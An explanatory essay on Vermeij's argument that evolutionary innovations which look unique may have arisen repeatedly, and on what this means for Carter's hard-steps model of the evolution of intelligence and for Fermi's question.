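# Vermeij on unique evolutionary innovations and whether the steps to intelligence were hard

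## Why would a one-time innovation suggest that intelligence is hard to evolve?

An evolutionary innovation is a new trait or way of living that gives a lineage a new function, such as photosynthesis or flight. Many innovations have evolved more than once, which biologists call convergent evolution. Birds, bats and insects, for example, evolved flight independently. A few innovations appear to have evolved only once, and biologists call these singularities. Several of them lie on the path that led to humans, and many writers have taken them as a sign that intelligent life is improbable. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij challenged that interpretation, arguing that innovations that look unique may have arisen several times, with the other origins lost from the record or shut out by the first.

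The standard example is the complex, or eukaryotic, cell, which has a nucleus and makes up every animal, plant and fungus. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (Lingam and Loeb, 2018) dates the earliest robust evidence of life to 3.7 billion years ago and the first eukaryotes to about 1.8 billion years ago, so for nearly two billion years all life consisted of simple cells. Most biologists think complex cells arose when a bacterium began living inside another kind of simple cell, an archaeon, and became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies its energy. It is unclear how the bacterium got in, because only eukaryotes have the machinery to swallow other cells. All known eukaryotes trace back to one origin. If that origin was a fluke, life on most planets that have it may never get past the equivalent of bacteria, and if intelligence needs complex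 cells, it would not evolve there either.

### What observers are bound to see

Intelligence could be very unlikely to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* If most planets with life went on to produce intelligence, every civilisation that looked into its own past would find that its ancestors had evolved intelligence. It would find the same if only one in 10^1000 of those planets did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where the conditions for observers were met.

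The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the situation to trapping whatever is eating the wheat in a barn. The culprits are either mice or rats, and the first animal caught is a mouse. But the trap is too small for rats, so the catch would probably have been a mouse on either theory and favours neither. Likewise, given that someone on Earth is asking, the presence of life on Earth has probability one whether life is common or rare.

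The same goes for anything that intelligence requires. If observers cannot exist without complex cells, they will find complex cells in their ancestry however unlikely those cells were to evolve. To learn something about the odds, we need a fact that the existence of observers does not guarantee, and Carter used the date at which observers appeared on Earth.

### Carter's argument from timing

The argument compares three lengths of time. The expected time is how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if nothing cut the process short. The actual time is how long it took on Earth, roughly 5 billion years by Carter's figures. The habitable time is how long Earth can support life, which Carter equated with the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime of about 10 billion years. The actual and habitable times agree within a factor of two, which is odd because one depends on biology and the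 other on stellar physics. The expected time is unknown and cannot be calculated from evolutionary theory.

If the expected time for intelligence to evolve were much shorter than the time Earth stays habitable, intelligence should have appeared when Earth was young. Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay.

Suppose instead that the two are about equal. That would fit the observed dates, but it would require a coincidence between unrelated processes. Shulman and Bostrom state the underlying assumption that someone who knows nothing about the expected time should spread their belief over many orders of magnitude, so only a small share of it falls between one and ten billion years.

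In the remaining case, intelligence is expected to take much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. On most planets, the star stops supporting life before intelligence evolves, so there are no observers. On the rare planets where intelligence does evolve, it typically takes a good part of the available time. Observers would therefore see what humans see, a rough agreement between the time intelligence took and the habitable time, without any coincidence. Carter chose this case and concluded that intelligence was improbable on Earth and is rare elsewhere.

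The reasoning depends a good deal on not knowing how long intelligence should take to evolve. It won't persuade anyone with biological grounds for expecting a few billion years. It also fails if something held evolution back, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, where they point to the long wait for a suitable environment.

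Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned the argument into a Bayesian calculation. They gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time for four transitions (life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence), then updated on the dates of those transitions. They found that the expected waits are probably longer than the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also proved that the likelihood of the observed dates does not fall to zero as the expected waits go to infinity. The dates alone therefore cannot set an upper limit on the expected waits, and the upper end of the estimate depends on the longest wait one chooses to consider.

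Carter's conclusion bears on the question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 about where everybody was. A spacefaring species could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, yet none has visibly come here. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gave that name to whatever obstacles keep dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space.

### The mathematics of hard steps

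In Carter's model, intelligence requires several hard steps rather than a single freak event. A hard step is a change that is necessary for intelligent life and would be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates the effect of limited time with the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with only a dozen.

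Call the habitable time T and the number of hard steps n, and let a₁, a₂, … aₙ be their mean waiting times, all far greater than T. Each step has a constant chance per year of happening once the step before it is complete. Taken alone, a step with mean wait a has a chance of about T/a of happening within T. If the steps could come in any order, the chance of completing them all would be the product of these fractions. Only one of the n! possible orders will do, so the chance of finishing in time is

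P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Suppose intelligence requires three steps, each with a mean wait of 50 billion years, on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years. Each step alone has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in that time. The chance that all three happen is 1 in 1,000 in any order, and about 1 in 6,000 in the required order. Doubling the habitable time would make success eight times as likely, because the chance grows with the cube of that time.

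Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, show that this power law still holds under many complications, including fixed delays, which in effect shorten T, and steps that a planet gets only one chance to pass. They also note that the same mathematics has been used to describe the onset of cancer since 1953. A cell turns cancerous only after several mutations, each with an expected wait far longer than a human life, but a body has so many cells that one often acquires them all. Researchers have confirmed the predicted timing for cancer, which they can study in many people, including those who never fall ill, but they have only one case of the evolution of intelligence, and it is a success.

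On planets where intelligence evolves in time, the spacing of the steps doesn't depend on their mean waits, which enter the formula only as a constant divisor and so cancel. The steps are distributed like n points scattered at random along a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, each with the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time between the arrival of intelligence and the end of habitability. If T is 5.5 billion years and n is 5, as Lingam and Loeb propose, the steps should fall about 0.9 billion years apart, with another 0.9 billion left at the end. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, computed the same even spacing from a model in which each step had an expected wait a thousand times the planet's lifetime.

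Hanson illustrates the result with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks, in order, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial of ten numbers, and each later lock has one more dial, which makes it ten times harder than the one before. The right-hand column gives the averages over the rare runs in which all five locks open within the hour.

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time in successful runs (hours) |
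|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In successful runs, the two easy locks take about their usual time. The four-dial and five-dial locks take the same time, although one is ten times harder, because a run succeeds only if the burglar happens on both combinations far earlier than expected. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would still take an average of 0.2 or 0.3 hours in these runs. The two billion years that passed before complex cells appeared are therefore compatible with an expected wait of ten billion years or ten trillion.

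Timing can give a rough count of the hard steps, since more steps should leave less habitable time after the last one. Carter at first allowed only one or two because he believed that the Earth had about 5 billion habitable years left. After climate research cut that to about one billion, he raised the number to five or six. The count is imprecise because the gaps before, between and after the steps vary widely around their average. Hanson and colleagues get very different counts from two of these gaps. The 1.1 billion years that complex life has left implies 3.9 hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear implies 12.5.

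### Where uniqueness comes in

The argument so far does not require that any step happened only once. Carter's inference rests on timing, which cannot show which steps were hard or rank them by difficulty. Doing so requires other evidence, and the number of times an innovation evolved is an obvious candidate. The selection effect guarantees observers one origin of everything they depend on, but not a second.

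A rough calculation shows how strongly the lack of a second origin could suggest that complex cells are hard to evolve. If they take 50 billion years to evolve on average, the chance of no further origin in the 1.8 billion years since the first is about 96 percent. If they take half a billion years on average, the chance is below 3 percent. Finding only one origin would then favour the harder hypothesis by about 35 to 1. This calculation assumes that later origins were as likely to succeed as the first and would still be visible today. Vermeij challenges both assumptions.

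As Mills and colleagues recount, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler explicitly required in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* that a hard step be essential for an intelligent species and have occurred only once in the history of life. This rules out the eye, which evolved perhaps 40 times. Barrow and Tipler saw that a trait might look unique because every other lineage that had it died out, and they tried to exclude such cases by requiring that many genes code for the trait. They reasoned that such a trait is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces in the descendants. But the test doesn't work for a lineage that died out completely, because it has no descendants whose genes can be examined.

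Barrow and Tipler named ten hard steps, and later authors proposed their own lists. Mills and colleagues surveyed eight proposals and used the five most popular candidates as a working list, which matches an earlier list by Lingam and Loeb. The dates below come from Lingam and Loeb, and the last column shows when five evenly spaced steps would occur in a habitable period that began 4.5 billion years ago and will end in one billion years.

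| Candidate | Proposals that include it (of 8) | Date (billion years ago) | Date under even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Eukaryotic cells | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Animals (complex multicellular life) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Humans | 8 | about 0 | about 0 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks. Lingam and Loeb made this list by looking for important, rare transitions about 0.9 billion years apart, so the even spacing partly reflects how they searched. Their date for photosynthesis is a compromise among estimates ranging from 3.8 to 1.9 billion years ago. When they instead took five steps from a standard catalogue of major evolutionary transitions, the gaps ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 billion years.

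It is also doubtful that some of the candidates happened only once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that multicellular life has arisen more than 40 times, and animals count as unique only on narrower grounds related to their cells and ecology. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Mills and colleagues grant that the spacing of the five events is consistent with hard steps, but they judge that the main argument for calling these events intrinsically improbable is that each happened only once.

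## What did Vermeij find, and how can a repeated innovation look unique?

Vermeij's paper belongs to a long debate about whether evolution would take a similar course if it started again. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould posed the question in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* as a thought experiment about rewinding and replaying life's tape. *Replaying evolution* (Blount, 2017) explains that Gould expected a different living world because evolution's outcomes are so sensitive to the details of history, a sensitivity biologists call contingency. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fishes, summarizes the reasoning that evolution repeats itself because life on Earth has a finite set of niches, which pose problems with a finite number of engineering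 solutions.

Gould accepted that evolution sometimes repeats itself. Wong (2019) points out in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies* that Gould discussed crustaceans, which evolved similar feeding appendages several times because they shared a developmental starting point. But Gould thought this starting point could easily have been different.

Vermeij's view was closer to Conway Morris's. According to *Life, the Remake*, a 2006 press release from his university, UC Davis, he expected a replay of evolution to produce photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even language again, at different times and in somewhat different forms. Innovations that evolved only once are an obvious objection to this view, and Vermeij's paper is largely an attempt to answer it.

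### Unique innovations are older

Vermeij compiled a list of 23 innovations that biologists had regarded as unique and another of 55 that had evolved more than once. According to Live Science, which interviewed Vermeij in 2006, the unique innovations included the genetic code, sex, feathers and turtle shells, and the repeated ones included eyes, ears, multicellularity and the injection of venom. Vermeij then compared the ages of the innovations, dating each repeated one by its first known appearance, and found that the unique ones were significantly older. Most of the unique innovations arose more than half a billion years ago, though human language is much younger.

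The lists are not a random sample, so the fact that 55 of the 78 innovations evolved repeatedly can't tell us how common repetition is among innovations in general. The difference in age is more informative, because one might expect the unique innovations to be younger. Older innovations have had more time to evolve again. The method also favours early dates for repeated innovations, since the first of several origins tends to be older than a single origin.

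Vermeij offered two explanations. Evolution may have been less repeatable early in the history of life, in which case the old innovations really are unique. Or they may have evolved several times, and the evidence of the other origins has disappeared (information loss). Vermeij told Live Science that the first explanation was unlikely, because it would mean "the world has changed in some peculiar way". He thought it more likely that other species with the same traits had died out without leaving fossils.

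### How evidence of an origin disappears

To see how easily an origin could vanish, Vermeij looked at innovations that evolved repeatedly and recently enough that many of the separate origins are still recognisable. One is the labral tooth, a spine on the lip of a snail's shell that helps the snail attack shelled prey. In *Innovation and evolution at the edge*, an earlier study of the trait, Vermeij found that it had evolved at least 58 times. The first snails with a labral tooth appeared roughly 80 million years ago, and 357 of the 608 known species with one are already extinct.

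Each origin of such a trait founds a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. For three innovations that evolved repeatedly in molluscs, Vermeij found that between 28 and 71 percent of the origins had produced five or fewer known species. Mills and colleagues report the range as 50 to 75 percent of the clades that have a fossil record. On either figure, a large share of origins would be easy to lose. A few extinctions can remove a clade of five species, and so few species may leave no fossils. If all but one of the clades died out and left no fossils, the innovation would look unique.

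The argument is weakest when it moves from snail shells to the great innovations of early life. A spine on a shell is a minor improvement, whereas we might expect a major innovation to produce a large clade that is hard to lose. In at least one case, it did not. The chloroplasts of algae and plants descend from a photosynthetic bacterium that a complex cell captured more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought such a capture had happened only once. They have since found that the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* carries photosynthetic structures that its ancestors acquired from a different bacterial lineage, only 90 to 140 million years ago.

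The first capture led to more than 500,000 species of land plants and over 19,000 species of microbes, while the second has led to three known species. Mills and colleagues conclude that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise its fossils as a separate origin, and without fossils there would be no evidence of it at all. There is some debate about whether the amoeba's structures are true equivalents of chloroplasts. Those who think so point out that the amoeba makes proteins from genes in its own nucleus and imports them into the structures, which is a hallmark of an established cell organ.

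Evidence of separate origins can also disappear when both lineages survive. Biologists work out how lineages are related by comparing their genes. Over time, new mutations overwrite earlier ones at the same sites, until the number of differences no longer indicates how long ago two lineages separated. Geneticists call this saturation. Suppose two lineages split two billion years ago and each evolved the same innovation within the next five million years. To detect two origins, a biologist would need evidence from those five million years, such as a third lineage that branched off from one of the two before the innovation evolved and never acquired it. If that third lineage is extinct, or saturation has obscured where it branched off, the simplest reconstruction is a single origin in a common ancestor.

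Vermeij's second mechanism of loss therefore works best for origins that were close together in time or among close relatives. It works less well for two origins in distant branches of the tree of life, because many lineages without the innovation lie between them.

### How the first origin can block later ones

A repeated innovation can also look unique because the later attempts failed. The first lineage to have it may take the available resources and improve over millions of years, leaving a newcomer with a crude version unable to compete. This advantage is called incumbency, or a priority effect. Vermeij's example was the genetic code. Early organisms readily swapped genes, as bacteria still do, and UC Davis reports Vermeij's view that any rival code that arose later could not have spread. Charles Darwin similarly suggested in a letter that existing creatures would now devour the ingredients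 of any new life before it could form.

Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, worked out how incumbency might operate for phototrophy, the use of light as an energy source. Phototrophy has evolved twice, once using chlorophyll and once using retinal. Both systems capture energy by pumping protons across a membrane. The chlorophyll system needs a large protein complex with at least eight pigments and other helper molecules, and typically pumps two to four protons for each photon it absorbs. The retinal system, which many microbes use, is one small protein with a single pigment and pumps one proton per photon. The chlorophyll system captures more energy when light is scarce, while the retinal system captures more energy per unit of protein when light is plentiful.

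The researchers modelled both systems at 1,000 light levels, from near darkness to full sunlight. At each level, they gave each system the amount of light-gathering pigment that maximised its energy output per unit of protein. The two systems performed equally at about 5 percent of the brightest level. Chlorophyll did better in dimmer light and retinal in brighter light, and the changeover roughly matches the light level at which retinal becomes over-represented in the ocean. Burnetti and colleagues conclude that the two systems together fill the niche. Even if a third system evolved easily, it would start out inefficient and lose to one of the other two at any light level.

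Burnetti and colleagues suggest that retinal came first. Chlorophyll could still have evolved later because, unlike retinal, it can also power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter, so even a poor early version would have been useful. Incumbency would then block only later systems that offered nothing new.

The model explains well why the two systems coexist, but it is weaker evidence that they have suppressed others. The researchers did not simulate a third system emerging, and nobody has found traces of one. They inferred that it would fail by assuming it would start out inefficient and compete for the same energy. The two known origins do suggest that phototrophy was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, at least on the early Earth.

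Limpets show how competition can affect where an innovation evolves again. A limpet has a cap-shaped shell and is easy for predators to eat once it is knocked off its rock. Vermeij (2016), in *The limpet form in gastropods*, counted at least 54 separate origins of this shape, including 14 in fresh water and 10 in the deep sea, and argued that limpets tend to originate where predators and competitors are scarce. An innovation without such refuges might have evolved far fewer times.

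### How finely should an innovation be described?

The number of origins also depends on what counts as the same innovation. Vermeij argued that many supposedly unique traits belong to larger classes of traits with similar functions. Feathers are unique as structures, for example, but bats fly without them and fur also keeps an animal warm. Phototrophy evolved twice if it means getting energy from light, but once if the term is limited to splitting water and releasing oxygen.

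It is difficult to count how many times even a form as simple as the limpet has evolved. Vermeij included a Hawaiian stream snail that can still close its shell, which other limpets cannot do effectively, and left out the barnacles and sea urchins that have approached the same shape. Almost any innovation can be counted as repeated or unique, depending on how broadly or narrowly it is described.

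For the hard-steps argument, the description of an innovation should include only what the later steps needed. If animals needed oxygen, the retinal system does not count as a second origin of what made them possible. If they only needed some way of supplying plenty of chemical energy, more innovations could count. Whether an innovation counts as unique therefore depends on what the later steps required, which is uncertain for most of the proposed steps.

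Ord and Summers (2015) provide some support for Vermeij's emphasis on function. In *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, they surveyed ten years of published reports of repeated evolution in animals. They found fewer reports for more distantly related lineages, even though there are far more pairs of distant relatives than of close ones, and concluded that Gould "was generally right" about long timescales. But the decline was strongest for body form and much weaker for behaviour and physiology. Cases in which different structures did the same job were common among both close and distant relatives.

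So Gould may be right about structures and Vermeij about functions. The survey can't settle this, because it counts reported cases, and biologists may be more likely to look for repetition among close relatives. It also covers only animals, and several of the disputed innovations are much older than animals.

### How much evidence is a single origin?

Wong argues that innovations that evolved only once are evidence for contingency, just as convergent evolution is evidence against it, and proposes weighing the two by their likelihoods. The more unique forms there are relative to repeated ones, the more contingent evolution would appear to be. Vermeij's objection applies to the counts in this comparison. If some of the forms counted as unique evolved more than once but the other instances were lost, the evidence for contingency is weaker than it looks.

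A simple calculation, which comes from neither author, shows how much weaker. Suppose an innovation is easy, and that after its first origin it would be expected to arise and establish itself m more times. Suppose also that each of these origins has a probability s of being recognisable today. If the origins are independent, the number we can recognise follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random events, with an average of m × s. The chance of recognising none of them, so that the innovation looks unique, is

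P(only one origin seen) = e^(−ms)

If the innovation is hard, a second origin is so unlikely that the chance of seeing only one is close to 1. An apparently unique origin therefore favours "hard" over "easy" by a factor of about 1/e^(−ms), or e^(ms). Information loss lowers s and incumbency lowers m, so both reduce this factor.

| Further origins expected (m) | Chance each is recognisable (s) | Chance of seeing only one origin if easy | Odds in favour of "hard" |
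|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 to 1 |

Someone who starts out thinking "hard" and "easy" equally likely would end up 99 percent confident in "hard" in the first row and 62 percent in the second. For complex cells, the earlier odds of about 35 to 1 fall to about 1.4 to 1 if only one in ten later origins would be recognisable.

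The odds can get very close to even, but they never favour "easy". An incomplete record is therefore a reason to be agnostic about how hard an innovation was, but it doesn't support the claim that the innovation would happen again in a replay. Vermeij has to base that claim on the innovations known to have evolved repeatedly. These show that many useful traits evolve readily, but we lack this kind of evidence for the disputed innovations.

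Information loss also doesn't easily explain the lack of recent origins, because it mostly erases old ones. An innovation that was easy two billion years ago might be expected to keep evolving, as the capture of photosynthetic bacteria did in *Paulinella*. This problem is more serious the easier the innovation is supposed to be. Suppose that biologists would notice any origin from the last 100 million years. An innovation that takes 20 million years on average would have less than a 1 percent chance of not appearing in that period. One that takes 500 million years on average would have an 82 percent chance of not appearing, even though that average is still far too short for the innovation to count as a hard step.

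Lost evidence can therefore make an innovation of moderate difficulty look unique even if it evolved more than once. For a very easy innovation to look unique, something must also have stopped it from evolving again. Incumbency or a change in the environment could have done this. So could inheritance of the innovation by nearly every living thing, since a lineage that already has a genetic code, for example, can't evolve its first one.

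Any particular lost origin is difficult to confirm, because a lineage that left neither fossils nor descendants leaves nothing to find. Biologists can test the idea indirectly, because if Vermeij is right, new species and fossils should gradually reveal that some innovations thought to be unique evolved more than once. *Paulinella* is one such case, but a handful of cases would not show that most of the old innovations that appear unique only do so because other origins were lost.

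### Does Vermeij still hold this view?

In a later study, also in PNAS, Vermeij and Tracy Thomson traced when new traits appeared in molluscs over some 540 million years. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports that 46 of the 96 traits they identified, such as spiral shells and the tiny teeth molluscs feed with, arose in the first 96 million years. The other 50 arose over the next 444 million. The rate fell from about one new trait every two million years to one every nine million.

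The press release calls all 96 traits unique, but Vermeij's description in it also includes the first occurrences of traits that evolved again later. The figures therefore show how fast new traits appeared, but not how many evolved only once. That rate should fall over time even if every trait were easy to evolve. Similarly, someone who draws cards from a deck and puts each one back will see fewer new cards over time, even though every card is equally easy to draw.

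Vermeij's comments on the study sound different from those of 2006. He says that "in the earliest stages, events are unique", whereas later ones are repeated over and over. This is close to the reading he had called unlikely, that early evolution really was less repeatable. Wong had already read the 2006 paper as accepting contingency for the early history of life while denying it for later periods. But Vermeij (2025), in *Repeated evolution*, still starts from the premise that most adaptive traits evolved several times, and adds the example of the spiral ridges inside snail shells, which evolved at least 46 times. Vermeij seems to have become more willing to treat the early period as different in kind, without giving up the broader claim that evolution is predictable.

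The mollusc study also hints that incumbency matters. New traits appeared more often again after mass extinctions, with smaller peaks in the Triassic and the Cenozoic. Vermeij and Thomson suggest that conditions after an extinction favoured traits that broke with the norm. We would also expect these peaks if established species had been holding newcomers back, but extinctions change so much else about the environment that we can't tell from the peaks which factor was responsible.

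## Does doubt about uniqueness defeat the hard-steps model and its answer to Fermi's question?

Vermeij's argument weakens the case for using uniqueness to identify hard steps. It does not affect Carter's inference from timing, which does not depend on how often a step occurred. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that discovering a second, independent origin of complex cells would rule out extremely long expected waits for them. The mere possibility that a second origin existed and vanished does not rule out such waits. Anyone who wants to reject hard steps altogether still needs another explanation of why humans appeared when about four-fifths of Earth's habitable time had passed.

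### Did life have to wait for the environment?

Mills and colleagues, who build on Vermeij, proposed such an explanation in *Science Advances* in February 2025. In their alternative, there are no hard steps. Each innovation needed certain conditions, which arrived in sequence as Earth changed, and humans came late because the conditions they needed arrived late.

Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesis began to accumulate, and it probably held only 1 to 10 percent of today's level for a long time after that. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need about 53 to 59 percent of today's level. The atmosphere may have briefly reached that level earlier, but it has stayed there only for the last 400 million years or so, which means Earth has been fit for humans for roughly the last 9 percent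 of its history. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88 percent of today's level, so a fuel-burning industrial civilisation could not have arisen much earlier either.

These windows explain when an innovation evolved, but not why it evolved only once. If a lack of oxygen had held many lineages back, we would expect several of them to make the same advance once oxygen rose. Mills and colleagues therefore need Vermeij's mechanisms, information loss and incumbency, to explain why only one lineage of each kind is known. They add a related mechanism called "pulling up the ladder", in which an innovation destroys the conditions for its own origin. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it.

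Mills and colleagues present a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but they do not claim to have falsified the model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Their alternative fits some steps better than others. Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the origin of life or of photosynthesis, because both came before oxygen was abundant. Photosynthesis may have had to wait for the oceans to cool. Some chemical evidence does point to early seas above 70°C, but many climate models put them between 0 and 40°C.

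Complex cells needed at most 0.4 percent of today's oxygen level, and Earth has had that much for about 2.2 billion years. The oldest fossils that look like complex cells are about 1.65 billion years old, so a lack of oxygen doesn't explain the gap of more than half a billion years. Researchers disagree about how much oxygen animals needed and how much there was.

We also need to know why the windows opened so late compared with the lifetime of the Sun. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, points out that if a lack of oxygen delayed complex life, we still have to explain why oxygenation took about as long as a star lasts. Carter's coincidence would then need a geological explanation instead of a biological one. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow and that other planets may oxygenate faster. But if fast planets were common, most observers should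 live on one and find themselves early in its habitable period.

Sandora describes a model called the "easy stroll" that avoids this problem. In this model, intelligence evolves reliably after a certain time, but most planets stop being habitable long before then, as Mars did. Of the few that last long enough, most last only slightly longer than necessary. Observers would then usually find themselves near the end of their planet's habitable period, even though no biological step was hard. Sandora's reasons for favouring this model depend on the existence of many universes, but its explanation of the timing doesn't.

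### Were complex cells a lucky accident?

Complex cells are the best test of whether Vermeij's mechanisms can replace improbability as an explanation, because they are the strongest candidate for an innovation that is both unique and necessary. Vermeij suggested that several pairs of bacteria and archaea may have merged in similar ways, but only one line of descendants survived. Mills and colleagues add that some puzzling fossils from that era could be the remains of organisms that arose from separate mergers.

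Booth and Doolittle (2015), in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, also allow that other lineages of nearly complex cells may have existed and gone extinct. But according to Mills and colleagues, they called it "ecologically naive" to think that the ancestors of today's complex cells had outcompeted the rest. So they accept that information loss is possible but doubt this form of incumbency.

They also doubt that the origin of complex cells was unusually improbable. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Story-telling and the origin of eukaryotes* (2015), a blog post about their paper, they say that the sequence of steps leading to the red kangaroo, or to Mozart, is absurdly improbable too. Any outcome looks improbable if we specify every step that led to it, rather than only the function that later steps needed.

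The biochemist Nick Lane argues that there was a true bottleneck. According to *The unseen world*, Lane and the biologist William Martin calculated that mitochondria increased the energy available per gene by three to five orders of magnitude, which let cells and their genomes grow much larger. On this view, simple cells could not become complex gradually, because they lacked the energy until one had taken in another. Such a merger would have been difficult if neither partner could swallow cells.

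Lane also objects to explaining missing lineages too readily by extinction. In *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, Lane notes that at least 1,000 living species of eukaryotes have a simple structure and lack ordinary mitochondria. More complex relatives have not driven them out, yet all of these species descend from more complex ancestors. If primitive forms had once lived in the same way, competition would be a poor explanation for why none are left. Lane was arguing against the theory that a cell with a nucleus existed before mitochondria, but the point also makes it harder to believe that competition removed every rival merger. It has less force against chance extinction, which could have removed a few small lineages without competition.

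The energy argument is disputed. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a review of theories about mitochondria, points out that some eukaryotes without mitochondria have barely more genes than large bacteria. This suggests that a cell could swallow others without the extra energy. But the review also finds no genetic trace of any parallel lineage of complex cells. A lineage that died out completely would leave no trace, so the lack of one doesn't refute Vermeij, but nothing yet confirms the lost mergers.

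Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, argue that organisms commonly live inside the cells of other organisms. For instance, between 10 and 15 percent of insects depend on bacteria that live in their cells. In most of the paper's examples, however, the host cells are already complex. The paper also mentions bacteria living inside other bacteria, but Georgi Marinov, a reader of the 2015 blog post, objected that there was no known case with an archaeon as the host, which is the kind of merger that matters here.

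Recent work makes it look less likely that complex cells arose through a single freak event. Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo, commenting on *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, describes a growing view that they emerged gradually, within communities of microbes that exchanged genes. A gradual origin could still be improbable, since a series of moderately unlikely changes can be as rare as one very unlikely one. For now, the origin of complex cells remains a serious candidate for a hard step, though a weaker one than its apparent uniqueness suggests.

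Animals are the weakest of the other biological candidates, because at least four other groups have evolved complex bodies made of many cells. Animals stand out mainly because their cells can swallow other cells, while plants and fungi have cell walls that prevent it. The case for the origin of life is unresolved. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that life could have begun at least ten times with only one lineage surviving, but nobody knows how it began.

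*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) also takes up a more basic challenge to Carter, which comes from Whitmire. Carter treated the existence of life on Earth as uninformative, but Whitmire argues that we should ask how probable life was before it appeared, and that its existence then favours the view that life begins easily. This dispute is about how to reason from our own existence and doesn't depend on Vermeij's argument.

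### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded to the preprint by Mills and colleagues in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, and added a note when the final version came out in February 2025. Hanson grants that any single step might have been delayed until conditions were right, but objects that this does not explain the overall pattern. The major steps are spaced roughly equally, and the typical gap is about as long as the billion years Earth has left. Without hard steps, Hanson writes, that match would be "a remarkable coincidence". We also see no other civilisations, which suggests that something makes visible ones extremely rare.

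The even spacing is weaker evidence than it appears. Mills and colleagues found gaps averaging 0.84 billion years, using the earliest undisputed evidence for each of the five candidates. The shortest gap was 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest was 1.1 to 1.4 billion. But hard steps produce equal gaps only on average, and the gaps in any one history should vary widely.

If we scatter five points at random along 5.5 billion years, the shortest of the six resulting pieces will average about 0.15 billion years and the longest about 2.2 billion. The chance that every piece is at least x billion years long is

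P = (1 − 6x/5.5)⁵

The shortest interval in Hanson's account is the 0.4 billion years before life appeared. Under the hard-steps model, the chance that all six intervals would be at least that long is about 6 percent. In Lingam and Loeb's list, the shortest interval is 0.8 billion years, and the corresponding chance is about 1 in 30,000. These histories are more regular than hard steps would normally produce, most likely because people chose the events partly for their spacing, as Lingam and Loeb did.

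The typical gap also depends on how many events are on the list. Any five events that end with humans will be about 0.9 billion years apart on average, because they have to fit into 4.5 billion years, and any ten would be about 0.45 billion years apart. The match with Earth's remaining billion years therefore partly reflects the decision to list five.

That still leaves the late arrival of humans unexplained, along with the long wait for complex cells before it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that a rival theory must explain both. They tested the oxygen explanation by changing their model so that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen had risen, 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed, 340 million years ago. This made short waits more probable, but more than 60 percent of the probability still fell on waits so long that intelligence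 had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving.

Much of that result comes from the starting assumptions. In their two-step models, 34 percent of the probability was already on such tiny chances before they considered any dates. Avoiding a pessimistic answer requires ruling out very long waits in advance. A three-step model, for example, gives even a 10 percent probability that intelligence had a better than 10 percent chance of evolving only if no expected wait can exceed about 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unrealistic, but the dates cannot show that it is wrong. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) calls our late position only "weak evidence" that intelligence is slow to evolve once life exists.

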